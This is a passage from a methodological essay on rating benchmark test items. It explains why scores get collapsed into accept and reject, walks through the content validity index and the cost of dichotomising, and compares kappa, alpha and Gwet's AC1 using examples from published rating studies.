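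Requiring raters to explain only low scores makes criticism more work than approval. A tired rater can avoid writing by giving a 3, so the rule may encourage leniency. Most of the naturalness scores were high, but there was no comparison group whose comments were optional, so we can't tell whether the rule contributed. Asking raters to explain some randomly chosen high scores as well would make the effort more even.

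### Answering before seeing the key

None of these forms requires raters to work through the item as a test-taker would. If raters see the key to the atomic-number question first, they will probably confirm that "zero" is right and move on. If they have to choose an answer themselves, they must compare the options and will notice that "does not change" is also right. They will also discover missing information, since they cannot finish a calculation without the necessary figures.

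Exam records suggest these faults are important to look for. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* analyzed six years of exams and found that staff had to correct 0.6% of questions, most often because several answers were correct or the answer key was wrong. The most consistent warning sign was that few students chose the keyed answer, but fixed thresholds still missed many flawed questions.

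*OKBench* had four raters complete a three-step form. Each rater guessed the answers to 25 questions, answered again after reading the news articles, and then saw the answer keys and judged whether the articles supported them exactly. Raters could not return to earlier answers. With the articles, they chose the key all 100 times, but one rater then marked 12 of their 25 keys as unsupported, later explaining that they had been unsure about the date of the text. Because this rater had already chosen those 12 answers from the articles, the builders could tell that the rejections came from confusion about the form. The support ratings alone would have suggested that 12% of the keys were bad.

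Chen and colleagues reason that if a distractor is as valid as the keyed answer, experts who miss the keyed answer should mostly choose that distractor. If their wrong answers are scattered, the question is probably just hard for them. A mistake by someone outside their own field is weak evidence about the question's quality.

A rater can also pick the right answer and still see a problem with the question. In *UrduMMLU* (2026), annotators who found several options plausible had to choose the most precise one, which could hide an ambiguity. Annotators could therefore flag an item for having several correct answers, no correct answer or unclear wording, whether or not they had chosen an option.

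Flags from independent raters can help trace a defect to its source. For *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark on how models use memories of conversations, two annotators reviewed 200 candidate items without seeing the answer key. Both marked the same 31 items as impossible to understand in isolation, and 26 of these came from two extra rounds of generation run to fill a quota.

The order of the steps matters because reading the evidence can make a key look more obvious than it was. Chen and colleagues had their chemists answer first, then read the extract from the source paper, and then give scores. On 36 of 600 questions, at most four of the eight chemists had chosen the key, yet all their later ambiguity scores were above 3. Those questions may simply have been hard, but a builder with only the scores would not have known which 36 to check again.

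## Why scores are collapsed into accept and reject

A benchmark builder has to keep each item, drop it or have it rewritten, and a clarity score of 3 doesn't determine which. Because an item can't be partly included, every graded score eventually has to become a yes or a no. Many builders also binarise the ratings themselves, so the published result, and often the analysis, rests only on accepts and rejects.

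### Reasons for using two classes

A pass rate is easy to read and can reveal low scores that an average hides. Suppose 100 items have an average clarity of 4.6. Sixty might have scored 5 and forty 4, or ninety might have scored 5 and ten 1. If an item needs at least 4 to pass, the pass rates are 100% and 90%, which reveals the ten broken items in the second case. Medical researchers group their measurements for similar reasons. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* lists simpler analysis and easier presentation among the perceived advantages. It accepts that groups can help in tables, but argues that the analysis itself doesn't need them.

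Averaging also treats the steps on a scale as equal. If three raters score one item 4, 4 and 4 and another 5, 5 and 2, both items average 4. But if the step from 2 to 3, from broken to usable, is three times as large as each of the others, the five scores could be valued at 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The averages would then be 6 and about 5.3.

Statisticians have long argued about whether to treat ordinal scores as ordinary numbers, and those who object point to cases like this one. Defenders can reply that the spacing between scores often makes no difference. If two items' scores are each sorted and every score for the first item is at least as high as the matching score for the second, the first item's average can't be lower under any spacing. The spacing matters only when the results are mixed, such as 5, 5 and 2 against 4, 4 and 4. But with two or three raters per item, a single low score is enough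 to produce a mixed result, and benchmark builders most need guidance on those items.

Real scales have unequal steps. *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical model to responses from 865 people to estimate how wide a range of opinion each answer option covered. On one attitude question, "agree" covered a range about three times as wide as "disagree". These people were describing themselves, not rating test items, but there is no obvious reason why the steps of a clarity scale should be more even.

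Differences between high scores may also reflect the rater more than the item. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people rated how trustworthy the same 180 texts seemed. One averaged 3.53 and the other 2.75, and they differed mostly in the middle and upper part of the scale. If one rater gives a 5 to any question without a fault and another gives a 4 unless the question is excellent, accepting scores of 4 and above removes the difference. But if one rater habitually gives a 3 where the other gives a 4, the same cut-off rejects the first rater's questions and accepts the second's, even though their scores are only a point apart.

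Raters sometimes treat a graded scale as binary without being told to. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trained a model to ask research questions, first had people score questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through the scoring, more than 85% of the scores were 1 or 5.

Binarising the scores leaves the problem of unequal steps unsolved. With a cut-off of 4, scores of 1 to 3 become 0 and scores of 4 and 5 become 1, so only the step from 3 to 4 counts. This is a stronger assumption than equal steps, and it suits the data only if quality changes at the cut-off and hardly anywhere else.

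### The content validity index

Nurse researchers who develop questionnaires worked out a procedure for binarising expert ratings, called the content validity index (CVI), long before language models wrote test questions. Experts rate the relevance of each item from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counts as relevant. The item-level index (I-CVI) is the share of experts who rated the item relevant. If five of six did, the I-CVI is about 0.83.

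The index measures approval, which isn't the same as agreement. If all six experts give an item a 1, they agree perfectly and the I-CVI is 0. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) counts this focus as an advantage, along with the ease of computing and understanding the index. Its weakness is that experts who guessed would approve some items too. The paper therefore converts the I-CVI into a modified kappa, which subtracts a chance term:

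$$P_c = \frac{N!}{A!\,(N-A)!} \times 0.5^N \qquad\qquad \kappa^* = \frac{\text{I-CVI} - P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

*N* is the number of experts and *A* is the number who found the item relevant. *P<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of exactly *A* approvals if every expert decided by tossing a fair coin. For five approvals out of six, any of the six experts could be the one who objects, and each of these outcomes has a probability of 1/64. *P<sub>c</sub>* is therefore 6/64, or 0.094, and the modified kappa is (0.833 − 0.094) / (1 − 0.094), or about 0.82.

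The paper concludes that an I-CVI of 0.78 or more, from at least three experts, can count as evidence of good content validity. Applying the formula to small panels shows how strict this guideline is:

| Approvals | I-CVI | Chance term | Modified kappa | Meets 0.78? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.47 | No |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.67 | No |
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.156 | 0.76 | Yes |
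| 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.094 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 7 of 9 | 0.78 | 0.070 | 0.76 | Yes, after rounding |

With three or four experts, one objection fails an item. With five to eight, an item can pass with one objection, and with nine, it can pass with two.

Correcting for chance agreement barely changes the scores from larger panels. Wang and colleagues used thirteen experts, and their least-supported items had an I-CVI of 0.846 and a modified kappa of 0.845.

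The correction also assumes that an expert who guesses is equally likely to approve or reject an item, but a careless expert is more likely to approve nearly everything. Suppose six experts each approve 90% of items at random, without reading them. About 89% of the items would still get at least five approvals and meet the guideline, with a modified kappa of 0.82 for five approvals or 1 for six.

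The wording of the labels can matter more than the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues labelled a 3 "somewhat relevant", so that answer counted in an item's favour. Another common version of the scale uses "somewhat relevant" for a 2 and "quite relevant" for a 3, so the same opinion counts against the item.

Researchers calculate the index for a whole questionnaire either as the share of items that every expert approved or as the average of the I-CVIs. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nurse researchers were using both methods, and that readers could not always tell which one a study had used.

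The share of items approved unanimously can be much lower than the average I-CVI. Suppose six experts rate ten items. All six approve seven of the items, and four of the six approve each of the other three. The share with unanimous approval is 0.70, but the average I-CVI is (7 × 1 + 3 × 4/6) / 10, or 0.90. Since every expert rated every item, 0.90 is also the share of individual judgments that were favourable (54 out of 60). A benchmark paper could describe these ratings as "70% acceptable" if it counted items, or "90% acceptable" if it counted judgments.

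The average also doesn't show how the objections were spread across items. With four approvals each, all three disputed items would miss the 0.78 guideline. With five, five and two approvals, the average would still be 0.90, but only one item would miss it.

### What binarising costs

Statisticians usually call collapsing a score into two categories "dichotomising", and have objected to it for decades because it throws away information. Suppose a benchmark builder wants to know whether clearer items are better at separating strong models from weak ones, and has a clarity score *X* for each item and a measure *Y* of how well the item separates the models. Assume that *X* and *Y* are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is *r*. Then *Y* equals *rX* plus noise that is unrelated to *X*.

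The builder now replaces *X* with *B*, which is 1 for items above a cut *c* and 0 for the rest. Let *p* be the share of items above the cut. The new correlation follows in three steps:

1. Because *X* has a mean of 0, its covariance with *B* is the average of *X* times *B*. This is the integral of *x*φ(*x*) from *c* upwards, where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. The integral equals φ(*c*).
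2. The standard deviation of *B* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), as for any variable that is either 0 or 1.
3. Dividing the covariance by this standard deviation gives the correlation between *X* and *B*. The noise in *Y* is unrelated to *B*, so multiplying by *r* gives the correlation between *B* and *Y*.

$$r_{BY} = r \times \frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

For a split at the median, the density at the cut is 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so the correlation shrinks to 0.798 of its original value. If 90% of the items pass, the cut lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The density there is 0.1755 and the square root is 0.3, so the correlation shrinks to 0.585 of its original value. The loss is larger because nearly all the items have the same value.

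*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) expresses the information lost by splitting scores into two groups as a loss of sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a researcher needs 84 cases with full scores but 133 after a median split. With a cut one standard deviation from the mean, the loss is like discarding 55% of the sample. About 84% of items would pass such a cut if it lay below the mean. A benchmark builder who paid experts to rate 200 items would then get about as much statistical power from the accept-or-reject labels as from the full scores of 90 items.

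Splitting both variables weakens their correlation more than splitting only one. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) correct a mistake in Cohen's calculation for this case and show that a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.26 when both variables are split at the mean.

They also explain why a researcher may come to believe that binarising helped. They drew 10,000 random samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30. In 24% of the samples, the correlation went up after a median split, purely by chance. With samples of 300, this happened about 4% of the time. A small audit in which binary scores seem to work better is therefore weak evidence that they do.

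Cohen argues that the crudeness of a five-point scale doesn't justify collapsing it, because crude scores already contain measurement error and collapsing them adds more. The case for collapsing is stronger when the scores bunch together. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) makes an exception for variables that are highly skewed or nonlinearly related to another variable.

Collapsing scores into accept and reject can lose little information when most ratings are at the two ends of the scale. Suppose 40% of the scores are 1, 45% are 5, and 2, 3 and 4 get 5% each, similar to the pattern in the *IntelliAsk* pilot. With a cut-off of 4, the binary score has a correlation of 0.96 with the full score. If nearly all items score 4 or 5, the loss depends on whether the difference between those two scores is meaningful. The builder can check whether items that scored 5 also do better on an outside measure,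 such as how well they separate strong models from weak ones.

Two labels can also make a small difference look large. In *Beyond Belief*, the two human raters gave the texts that a model judge accepted an average of 3.24 for trustworthiness, and the texts it rejected an average of 2.95. A randomly chosen accepted text would have a higher human rating than a randomly chosen rejected one only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

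The builder can still accept or reject each item, but these losses are a reason to keep the scores afterwards, since the builder may want to compare question writers, look for causes of defects or choose items to repair.

### Ways to keep more of the information

The simplest remedy is to publish how many items received each score, for each criterion and each rater. Suppose two benchmarks of 100 items both have a pass rate of 90% at a cut-off of 4. In one, the ten rejected items are middling and all scored 3, while in the other they are broken and all scored 1. The full counts reveal this difference and let readers apply a stricter or looser cut-off. They take more space than a single percentage, and readers still have to judge what a 3 means.

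A third class is a compromise between a scale and two classes. Gelman (2015), in *gary mcclelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad*, published a reply from Gary McClelland, who objects even to splitting a variable into three. But McClelland accepts that if researchers need groups to explain their results, comparing the two extremes is better than splitting everyone at the median. A benchmark builder can leave middling items out of a comparison between good and bad ones, but still has to decide whether to include those middling items in the benchmark.

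*TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about data recorded over time, sorts items into accept, partial and reject. Reviewers reject an ambiguous question and mark a somewhat vague one as partial. But they also mark a clear question as partial when nobody can answer it from the data, so anyone who counts partial questions as accepted will include some that are useless as test items.

An ordinal model keeps every score without assuming equal steps. Wang and colleagues used one called the graded response model. Applied to the rating of items, it gives the probability that a rater awards a score of *k* or higher:

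$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

Here θ is the item's quality, *b<sub>k</sub>* is the quality at which an item has a 50% chance of scoring at least *k*, and *a* is how sharply scores respond to quality. If *a* is 2, *b<sub>4</sub>* is 0.5 and an item's quality is 1, its chance of scoring 4 or better is about 73%. The builder can still set a rule for accepting items, but can also see which ones are close to the cutoff.

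Estimating separate thresholds for each item takes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues had 865 respondents, while a benchmark item often has two or three ratings, so the builder has to assume that the thresholds are the same for all items. Even 865 answers can be too few if a question works badly. For one question, the estimated top threshold was 8.7 standard deviations above the average respondent, where there were no respondents.

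Builders can also ask yes-or-no questions from the start. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes QIMMA, a ranking of models on existing Arabic benchmarks. Its builders had two language models give each question-and-answer item a 1 or a 0 on ten criteria. Four concern the language: readable text, spelling, grammar and terminology. The other six are whether the question is clear, whether it is complete, whether the answer is well formed, whether the answer fits the question, whether the facts are right, and whether the whole item is coherent. The models had to explain every 0. Native Arabic speakers then reviewed an item if either model gave it fewer than seven points or the two models disagreed significantly. This process removed 436 of the 14,163 questions in ArabicMMLU, the largest school-exam benchmark.

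With such a form, the instructions set the cut-off, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether a 3 for spelling is good enough. An item with a minor typo can still earn the point for spelling if its meaning is clear. A model that is unsure about an item's facts must give it the point for accuracy, so a 1 for accuracy means only that the model found no clear error.

Adding up the ten points also creates a new graded scale, on which a wrong answer key loses an item no more points than bad spelling. An item with a wrong key could lose the points for fit and accuracy and still score 8. If both models deducted those points and gave the item an 8, the rules would not send it to a human reviewer.

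*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses many more questions, each much narrower. The method judges summaries and chatbot replies but could be adapted to test items. People divide a criterion such as fluency into parts and write yes-or-no questions for each. A language model adds variations and more detailed questions, then removes those that repeat others or stray from the criterion. The final checklists have 20 to 35 questions per criterion, and a text's score is the share of yes answers.

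On the summaries, twelve models used as raters agreed with one another more when they answered the checklist than when they gave scores from 1 to 5. Collapsing the scores into two categories afterwards closed only about a third of that gap, which suggests that the checklist's narrower questions helped more than its yes-or-no format.

A builder might use a checklist to see whether the vague Lorvanex question states the period, the comparison and the outcome to be measured. The answers would be yes, yes and no, so the builder would know what to fix. A score of two out of three looks middling, but the question is unusable without the outcome. Lee and colleagues count all answers equally because weighting them brought no reliable gain. That may suit an overall score for a summary, but a builder screening questions needs some answers to be decisive on their own.

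Checklists are also slow for people. Rating 20 summaries on four criteria took about 2,000 answers from each annotator, whereas a single scale per criterion would have taken 80. Checklists can also fail to separate bad items from worse ones. Among poor chatbot replies, the checklist gave uniformly low scores for how well the replies used the supplied facts, and a graded scale matched human ratings better. This matters little to a builder who drops every bad item, but more to one who wants to find those worth repairing.

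Some forms combine a scale with a yes-or-no question. Zheng and colleagues based their figures on their raters' fatal-flaw flags because the raters agreed poorly on the 1-to-5 scores. The researchers kept the scores as a guide to what kind of weakness a rater had seen. Of the 146 items that both raters had fully rated, 5 (3.4%) received a flag from at least one of them. But five flagged items were too few to establish whether the question writers whose items had more fatal flaws also did worse on automatic checks for broken items.

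## Agreement between raters before and after collapsing

If two people rate the same items independently and give similar scores, the scores probably reflect the items and not just the raters' habits. Both raters can still miss the same flaw, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. But when they disagree about whether an item is acceptable, at least one of them is wrong or the criterion is unclear.

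Different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same ratings. One coefficient can be slightly below 0 while another is above 0.9.

### Measuring agreement on one set of ratings

Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, had experts judge peer reviews of machine learning papers that language models had written. Two annotators independently scored 90 of the reviews from 1 to 5 for quality. With scores of 4 and 5 counted as acceptable, their verdicts were:

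| | Second annotator accepts | Second annotator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator accepts | 55 | 8 | 63 |
| First annotator rejects | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Total | 61 | 29 | 90 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the raters gave the same verdict. Here it is (55 + 21) / 90, or 84.4%. It is easy to understand, but raters who guessed without reading the reviews would also agree on some items by chance.

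Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. Its inventor is the same Jacob Cohen who calculated the cost of splitting scores into two groups. The first annotator accepted 70% of the reviews and the second 68%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept about 47% and both reject about 10%, so they would agree on 57%. Kappa compares the agreement above this level with the most that was possible:

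$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.844 - 0.571}{1 - 0.571} = 0.64 \qquad\qquad P_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is the raw agreement, *P<sub>e</sub>* is the chance agreement, and *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* are the shares of items that each rater put in class *k*. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected if the raters' verdicts were unrelated, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

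Cohen's kappa works for two raters. *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) describes the version for larger groups, Fleiss' kappa, which counts agreeing pairs of raters. If two of three raters accept an item and the third rejects it, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement on that item is a third. The chance agreement, *P<sub>e</sub>*, is the sum of the π<sub>k</sub>², where π<sub>k</sub> is the share of all raters' verdicts that fall in class *k*. For the 90 reviews, Fleiss' kappa is also 0.64.

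On a graded scale, both versions treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each pair of scores a penalty, usually the gap between them (linear weights) or the square of the gap (quadratic weights):

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} \qquad\qquad D_e = \sum_k \sum_l a_k b_l d_{kl}$$

*d<sub>kl</sub>* is the penalty for a pair of scores *k* and *l*. *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average penalty between the two raters' scores for the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average penalty if one rater's scores are matched with the other's at random.

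Duan and Li report a linear kappa of 0.56 and a quadratic kappa of 0.73 on the original five-point scale. Their annotators gave 52 reviews the same score, differed by one point on 35 and differed by two points on 3. The scores differed by 0.46 points on average, and the linear kappa implies that randomly paired scores would differ by about 1.0. The average squared difference was 0.52, against about 1.9 for random pairs. The quadratic kappa is higher because squaring leaves one-point differences unchanged but enlarges wider ones, which are more common in random pairs. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the weights.

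Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>*/*D<sub>e</sub>*, but its random pairs come from all the scores, no matter which rater gave them:

$$D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_k \sum_l n_k n_l d_{kl}$$

Here *n* is the total number of scores and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of times the raters gave score *k*. Alpha works with any number of raters and with items that some raters skipped. For accept and reject, with a penalty of 1 for each mismatch, *D<sub>o</sub>* is 14/90, or 0.156. The annotators gave 124 accepts and 56 rejects, so *D<sub>e</sub>* is 2 × 124 × 56 / (180 × 179), or 0.431. Alpha is again 0.64.

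Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's formula but changes the chance term. With *m* classes, it is:

$$P_e = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_k \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

For the 90 reviews, *P<sub>e</sub>* is 2 × 0.689 × 0.311, or 0.429, and AC1 is (0.844 − 0.429) / (1 − 0.429), or 0.73.

AC2 extends AC1 to graded scores by giving partial credit for scores that are close but not equal. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a match gets full credit, a one-point gap 15/16, a two-point gap 3/4, a three-point gap 7/16 and a four-point gap none. *P<sub>o</sub>* becomes the average credit, and the chance term is multiplied by *T*/*m*, where *T* is the sum of the credits over all *m* × *m* pairs of scores.

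### When nearly every item passes

The coefficients are fairly close for Duan and Li's reviews because the annotators rejected almost a third of them. They move apart when rejections are rare. Suppose two raters judge two sets of 100 items and disagree on ten items in each, with each rater making half of the lone objections:

| Set | Both accept | They disagree | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa and alpha | AC1 |
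|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the items rejected | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Few items rejected | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the second set, each rater accepts 95% of the items, so their verdicts would match 90.5% of the time by chance. Perfect agreement is only 9.5 percentage points higher, and ten disagreements are enough to erase that gap. In the first set, the gap is 50 points, so ten disagreements erase a much smaller share of it.

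This is one form of the prevalence paradox, in which high raw agreement comes with a low or negative kappa. If neither rater rejects anything, kappa can't be calculated, because *P<sub>e</sub>* is 1 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

Benchmark builders often face this problem because they usually ask people to rate items after automatic filters have removed the worst ones. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, for example, two annotators each rated 160 generated scenarios, and a judgment counted as a pass if all three of its ratings were at least 3. Of the 320 judgments, 307 passed. The annotators reached the same verdict on 147 scenarios, for a raw agreement of 91.9%.

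These counts are enough to reconstruct nearly the whole table. The annotators disagreed on 13 scenarios, and each disagreement contains exactly one failing judgment. There were only 13 failing judgments in total, so the annotators never failed the same scenario. Both passed the remaining 147.

The counts don't show how many of the 13 objections came from each annotator. If all came from one, chance agreement equals the observed 91.9% and kappa is 0. If one annotator made six and the other seven, chance agreement is 92.2% and kappa is about −0.04. Any other division gives a kappa between these two values. Alpha is −0.04 and AC1 is 0.91 however the objections were divided.

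So whenever one annotator found a scenario unacceptable, the other accepted it, and no agreement coefficient can show which of them was right.

However, a kappa near 0 is only weak evidence that these annotators can't recognise a bad scenario. If they had made their six and seven objections at random, they would have had about a 76% chance of never choosing the same scenario. With so few objections, a single scenario can also change kappa noticeably. If the same 13 objections had included one scenario that both annotators failed, kappa would have been about 0.12.

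A second check from the same project had lower raw agreement but probably a much higher kappa. Pairs of annotators judged whether AI agents had behaved safely in 160 recorded runs and agreed on 128 (80%). Model judges rated about 47% of the benchmark's runs unsafe on average. If the annotators also rated about half of their runs unsafe, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.6. That kappa would be better evidence that raters can tell good from bad than the 91.9% agreement on the scenarios is.

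### The dispute over Gwet's coefficients

*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron et al., 2026) reports two of these coefficients for the same ratings. For 50 German claims, three models extracted evidence from fact-checking articles and wrote justifications of the verdicts. Two annotators rated the evidence and justifications on six criteria from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged each annotator's scores over the three models before calculating agreement.

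| Criterion | Average gap in points | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the justification | 0.46 | −0.043 | 0.822 |
| Correctness of the justification | 0.73 | 0.419 | 0.764 |
| Average of all six criteria | 0.84 | 0.157 | 0.764 |

The annotators' scores were closest on coherence, yet that criterion has the lowest alpha. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the narrow range of the scores. Since 73% of the paired scores were within one point of each other and 93% within two, they conclude that the annotators had no large disagreements.

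That is a fair reading of the gaps, but the low alpha for coherence also limits what the scores can be used for. An alpha near 0 means that two scores for the same claim differed about as much as two scores picked at random, so the coherence scores can't show for which claims the models wrote less coherent justifications. This matters less in a study that mainly compared models, since alpha was calculated after averaging over the three models, which removed the differences between them. It would matter a great deal to a benchmark builder who wanted to use such scores to find the worst items.

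The statistician Kilem Gwet objects to kappa because its chance term treats every rating as a guess, whereas a careful rater who accepts 95 good items out of 100 may have guessed on very few. His coefficient, AC1, assumes that raters guess on only some items and estimates that share from how evenly the verdicts are split. With two classes and a share π of accepts, the estimated share of guesses is 4π(1 − π). Half of those guesses match by luck, so the chance term is 2π(1 − π). The estimated share of guesses is 100% when verdicts are evenly split, but 19% when 95% are accepts, which makes the chance term 9.5%.

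The argument therefore depends on whether a lopsided result shows that raters rarely guessed. It may, if nearly all the items are good and the raters read them carefully. But tired raters who accept everything without checking produce the same result. Suppose two raters each accept 96% of items at random without reading them. They would agree on about 92% of the items, with an AC1 of 0.92 and a kappa of 0. That AC1 is slightly higher than the AC1 for the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* scenarios.

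AC2 has the same weakness. If two raters each toss a coin for every item to choose between a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale, their AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.94 and their weighted kappa is 0.

Moons and Vandervieren also report a reply to Gwet from Kraemer and colleagues, who say it is well known that any measure is hard to make reliable in a very homogeneous population. On this view, a low kappa correctly indicates that the set contains too few bad items to show whether the raters can identify them.

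Duan and Li's annotators also tagged specific defects in the 90 reviews, and the results support this reply:

| Defect | Reviews with the tag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional or hostile | 9 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| Claims without evidence | 14 | 92.2% | 0.70 |
| Careless | 5 | 81.1% | 0.19 |
| Not constructive | 3 | 94.4% | −0.03 |

Only a tenth of the reviews were unprofessional, yet kappa is 0.94 because the annotators tagged the same reviews with one exception. For constructiveness, they agreed on 94.4% of the reviews but never gave the tag to the same review. Kappa can still be high when a defect is rare, but it depends on a handful of items, and Duan and Li warn that the figures for the two rarest defects are unreliable.

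The safest course for a builder is to publish the full table of verdicts, from which readers can calculate any of these coefficients. The table also shows how often, when one rater rejected an item, the other did too. In Duan and Li's table, 42 of the 56 rejections (75%) were of reviews that both annotators rejected. For the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* scenarios, the figure is 0 of 13. This is useful when the ratings are meant to remove bad items, because agreement about the good ones can hide complete disagreement about which to remove.

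Builders who want to test the raters need a set with enough bad items. They can measure agreement on the candidates before any filtering, or mix in items with known defects.

Kappas for several criteria can be combined by averaging them, but the average is undefined if nobody rejected anything on one of the criteria. Moons and Vandervieren describe an alternative called pooling, which averages the observed agreements and the chance agreements across the criteria, then calculates one kappa from the two averages. In a simulation study they cite, the pooled kappa was nearly always closer to the true value than the averaged one. For Duan and Li's six defect tags, averaging gives 0.46 and pooling gives about 0.50.

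### What collapsing does to agreement

Two raters who give an item the same score still agree after the scores are binarised, so binarising either raises raw agreement or leaves it unchanged. Duan and Li's annotators gave the same score to 52 of the 90 reviews (58%) and the same verdict to 76 (84%). Of their 38 disagreements over scores, 24 were between scores in the same class, such as 4 and 5, and disappeared after binarising. The other 14 were between scores on opposite sides of the cut-off, so they remained.

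Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, report a similar rise. They asked people to rate 1,300 passages from parliamentary speeches on two five-point scales, one for reliance on evidence and one for reliance on intuition. Counting the top two scores as a yes and the other three as a no raised agreement from 48.6% to 71.6% for evidence and from 51.0% to 71.5% for intuition.

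"Agreement" here means the share of annotators who chose the most common score for a passage, which is a more generous measure than the share of annotator pairs who agree. If three of five annotators say yes and two say no, agreement is 60%, but only four of the ten possible pairs agree. With five annotators and two classes, agreement can't fall below 60%, however unclear the passage is.

Much of the rise could be mechanical, because collapsing the scores raises agreement even among random ratings. If five annotators ignored the passage and each picked one of the five scores at random, on average 46% of them would share the most common score. After the same collapse into yes and no, 70% would share the most common answer. This is a gain of about 24 percentage points, compared with 23 and 20 for the real ratings.

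The comparison is rough because real annotators don't use all five scores equally often and the researchers planned ten annotators for some passages. Still, the higher percentages aren't evidence that annotators understood the passages more similarly when choosing between yes and no.

Saleth and colleagues got a much clearer improvement by averaging over more people. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between passages. It was 0.14 for a single annotator's evidence score and 0.16 for intuition, but 0.62 and 0.65 for the average of ten annotators. The standard formula for the average of *k* raters, where *r* is the value for one, is:

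$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For three raters, a common number in benchmark audits, it gives only about 0.33 for evidence and 0.36 for intuition.

Kappa corrects for some of the automatic rise in agreement after collapsing, because chance agreement rises too. Two raters who use five scores equally often and at random agree 20% of the time. If the top two scores become a yes and the other three a no, they agree 52% of the time. Kappa can go up or down after collapsing, depending on where on the scale the raters disagree.

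For Duan and Li's reviews, whether collapsing seems to have raised or lowered agreement depends on the weights. The binary kappa of 0.64 is lower than the quadratic kappa of 0.73 but higher than the linear kappa of 0.56. Binary and weighted kappa measure different things, because weighted kappa gives a 3 against a 4 the same partial credit as a 4 against a 5, while binary kappa counts only the first pair as a disagreement.

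Neither study rated benchmark questions, so their percentages don't show how well raters would agree on them. But the mechanical effect of collapsing applies to any ratings, and a benchmark builder who reports agreement after collapsing scores into two categories should also report it for the original scores.

### When experts disagree about validity

Even a respectable kappa can be hard to interpret on its own. In *TerraBench*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked agreement on a random subset of the worked solutions in their benchmark of Earth-science tasks. They report a kappa of 0.694, which they call substantial and take as confirmation that their manual checks are reliable. "Substantial" usually refers to the range from 0.61 to 0.80 on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The scale's boundaries are a convention and don't depend on how common rejections are. A kappa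 of 0.694 means that two annotators agree on about 85% of the solutions if each accepts half of them, and on about 97% if each accepts 95%.

A low kappa isn't always caused by having too few bad items, either. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency built PubHealthBench, a multiple-choice benchmark on British public health guidance. They needed a reliably labelled set of questions to test whether a model could detect bad ones. They drew 150 questions from the earliest version of their pipeline, which made many more errors than the final one, so that the set would contain plenty of both valid and invalid questions.

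Two experts sorted each question into the first of five categories that applied:

1. The question and its options are valid.
2. The question is ambiguous, for example because it doesn't name the disease.
3. The options are too unclear to tell whether any of them is correct.
4. The answer key is wrong.
5. The key is correct, but another option is equally correct.

The experts agreed on 81% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.39, which implies a chance agreement of about 69%. That is well below the 92% for the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* scenarios, so there was much more room for agreement above chance. If the figures compare valid with invalid questions and the experts were about equally strict, each expert rejected roughly a fifth of the questions, and only about half of those were also rejected by the other.

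Harris and colleagues say that even experts found it hard to decide how much ambiguity a valid question may contain and how clearly the distractors must differ from the key. A public health specialist may know the guidance well and still be unsure whether a second option is "equally" correct or merely defensible. Knowing the subject better won't resolve this, because the experts disagree about the standard for a valid question.

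The two experts and a third colleague discussed every disagreement and agreed on a final label, but a different panel might have settled on different labels. The problem persisted in the finished benchmark. When experts reviewed a sample, most of the questions they marked as invalid had a distractor that could pass for an equally good answer.

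## Choosing the cut-off

When experts disagree about how much ambiguity a valid question may contain, they disagree about where "acceptable" ends. On a graded scale, the builder has to answer that with a number. Suppose each of 200 items has one clarity score from 1 to 5:

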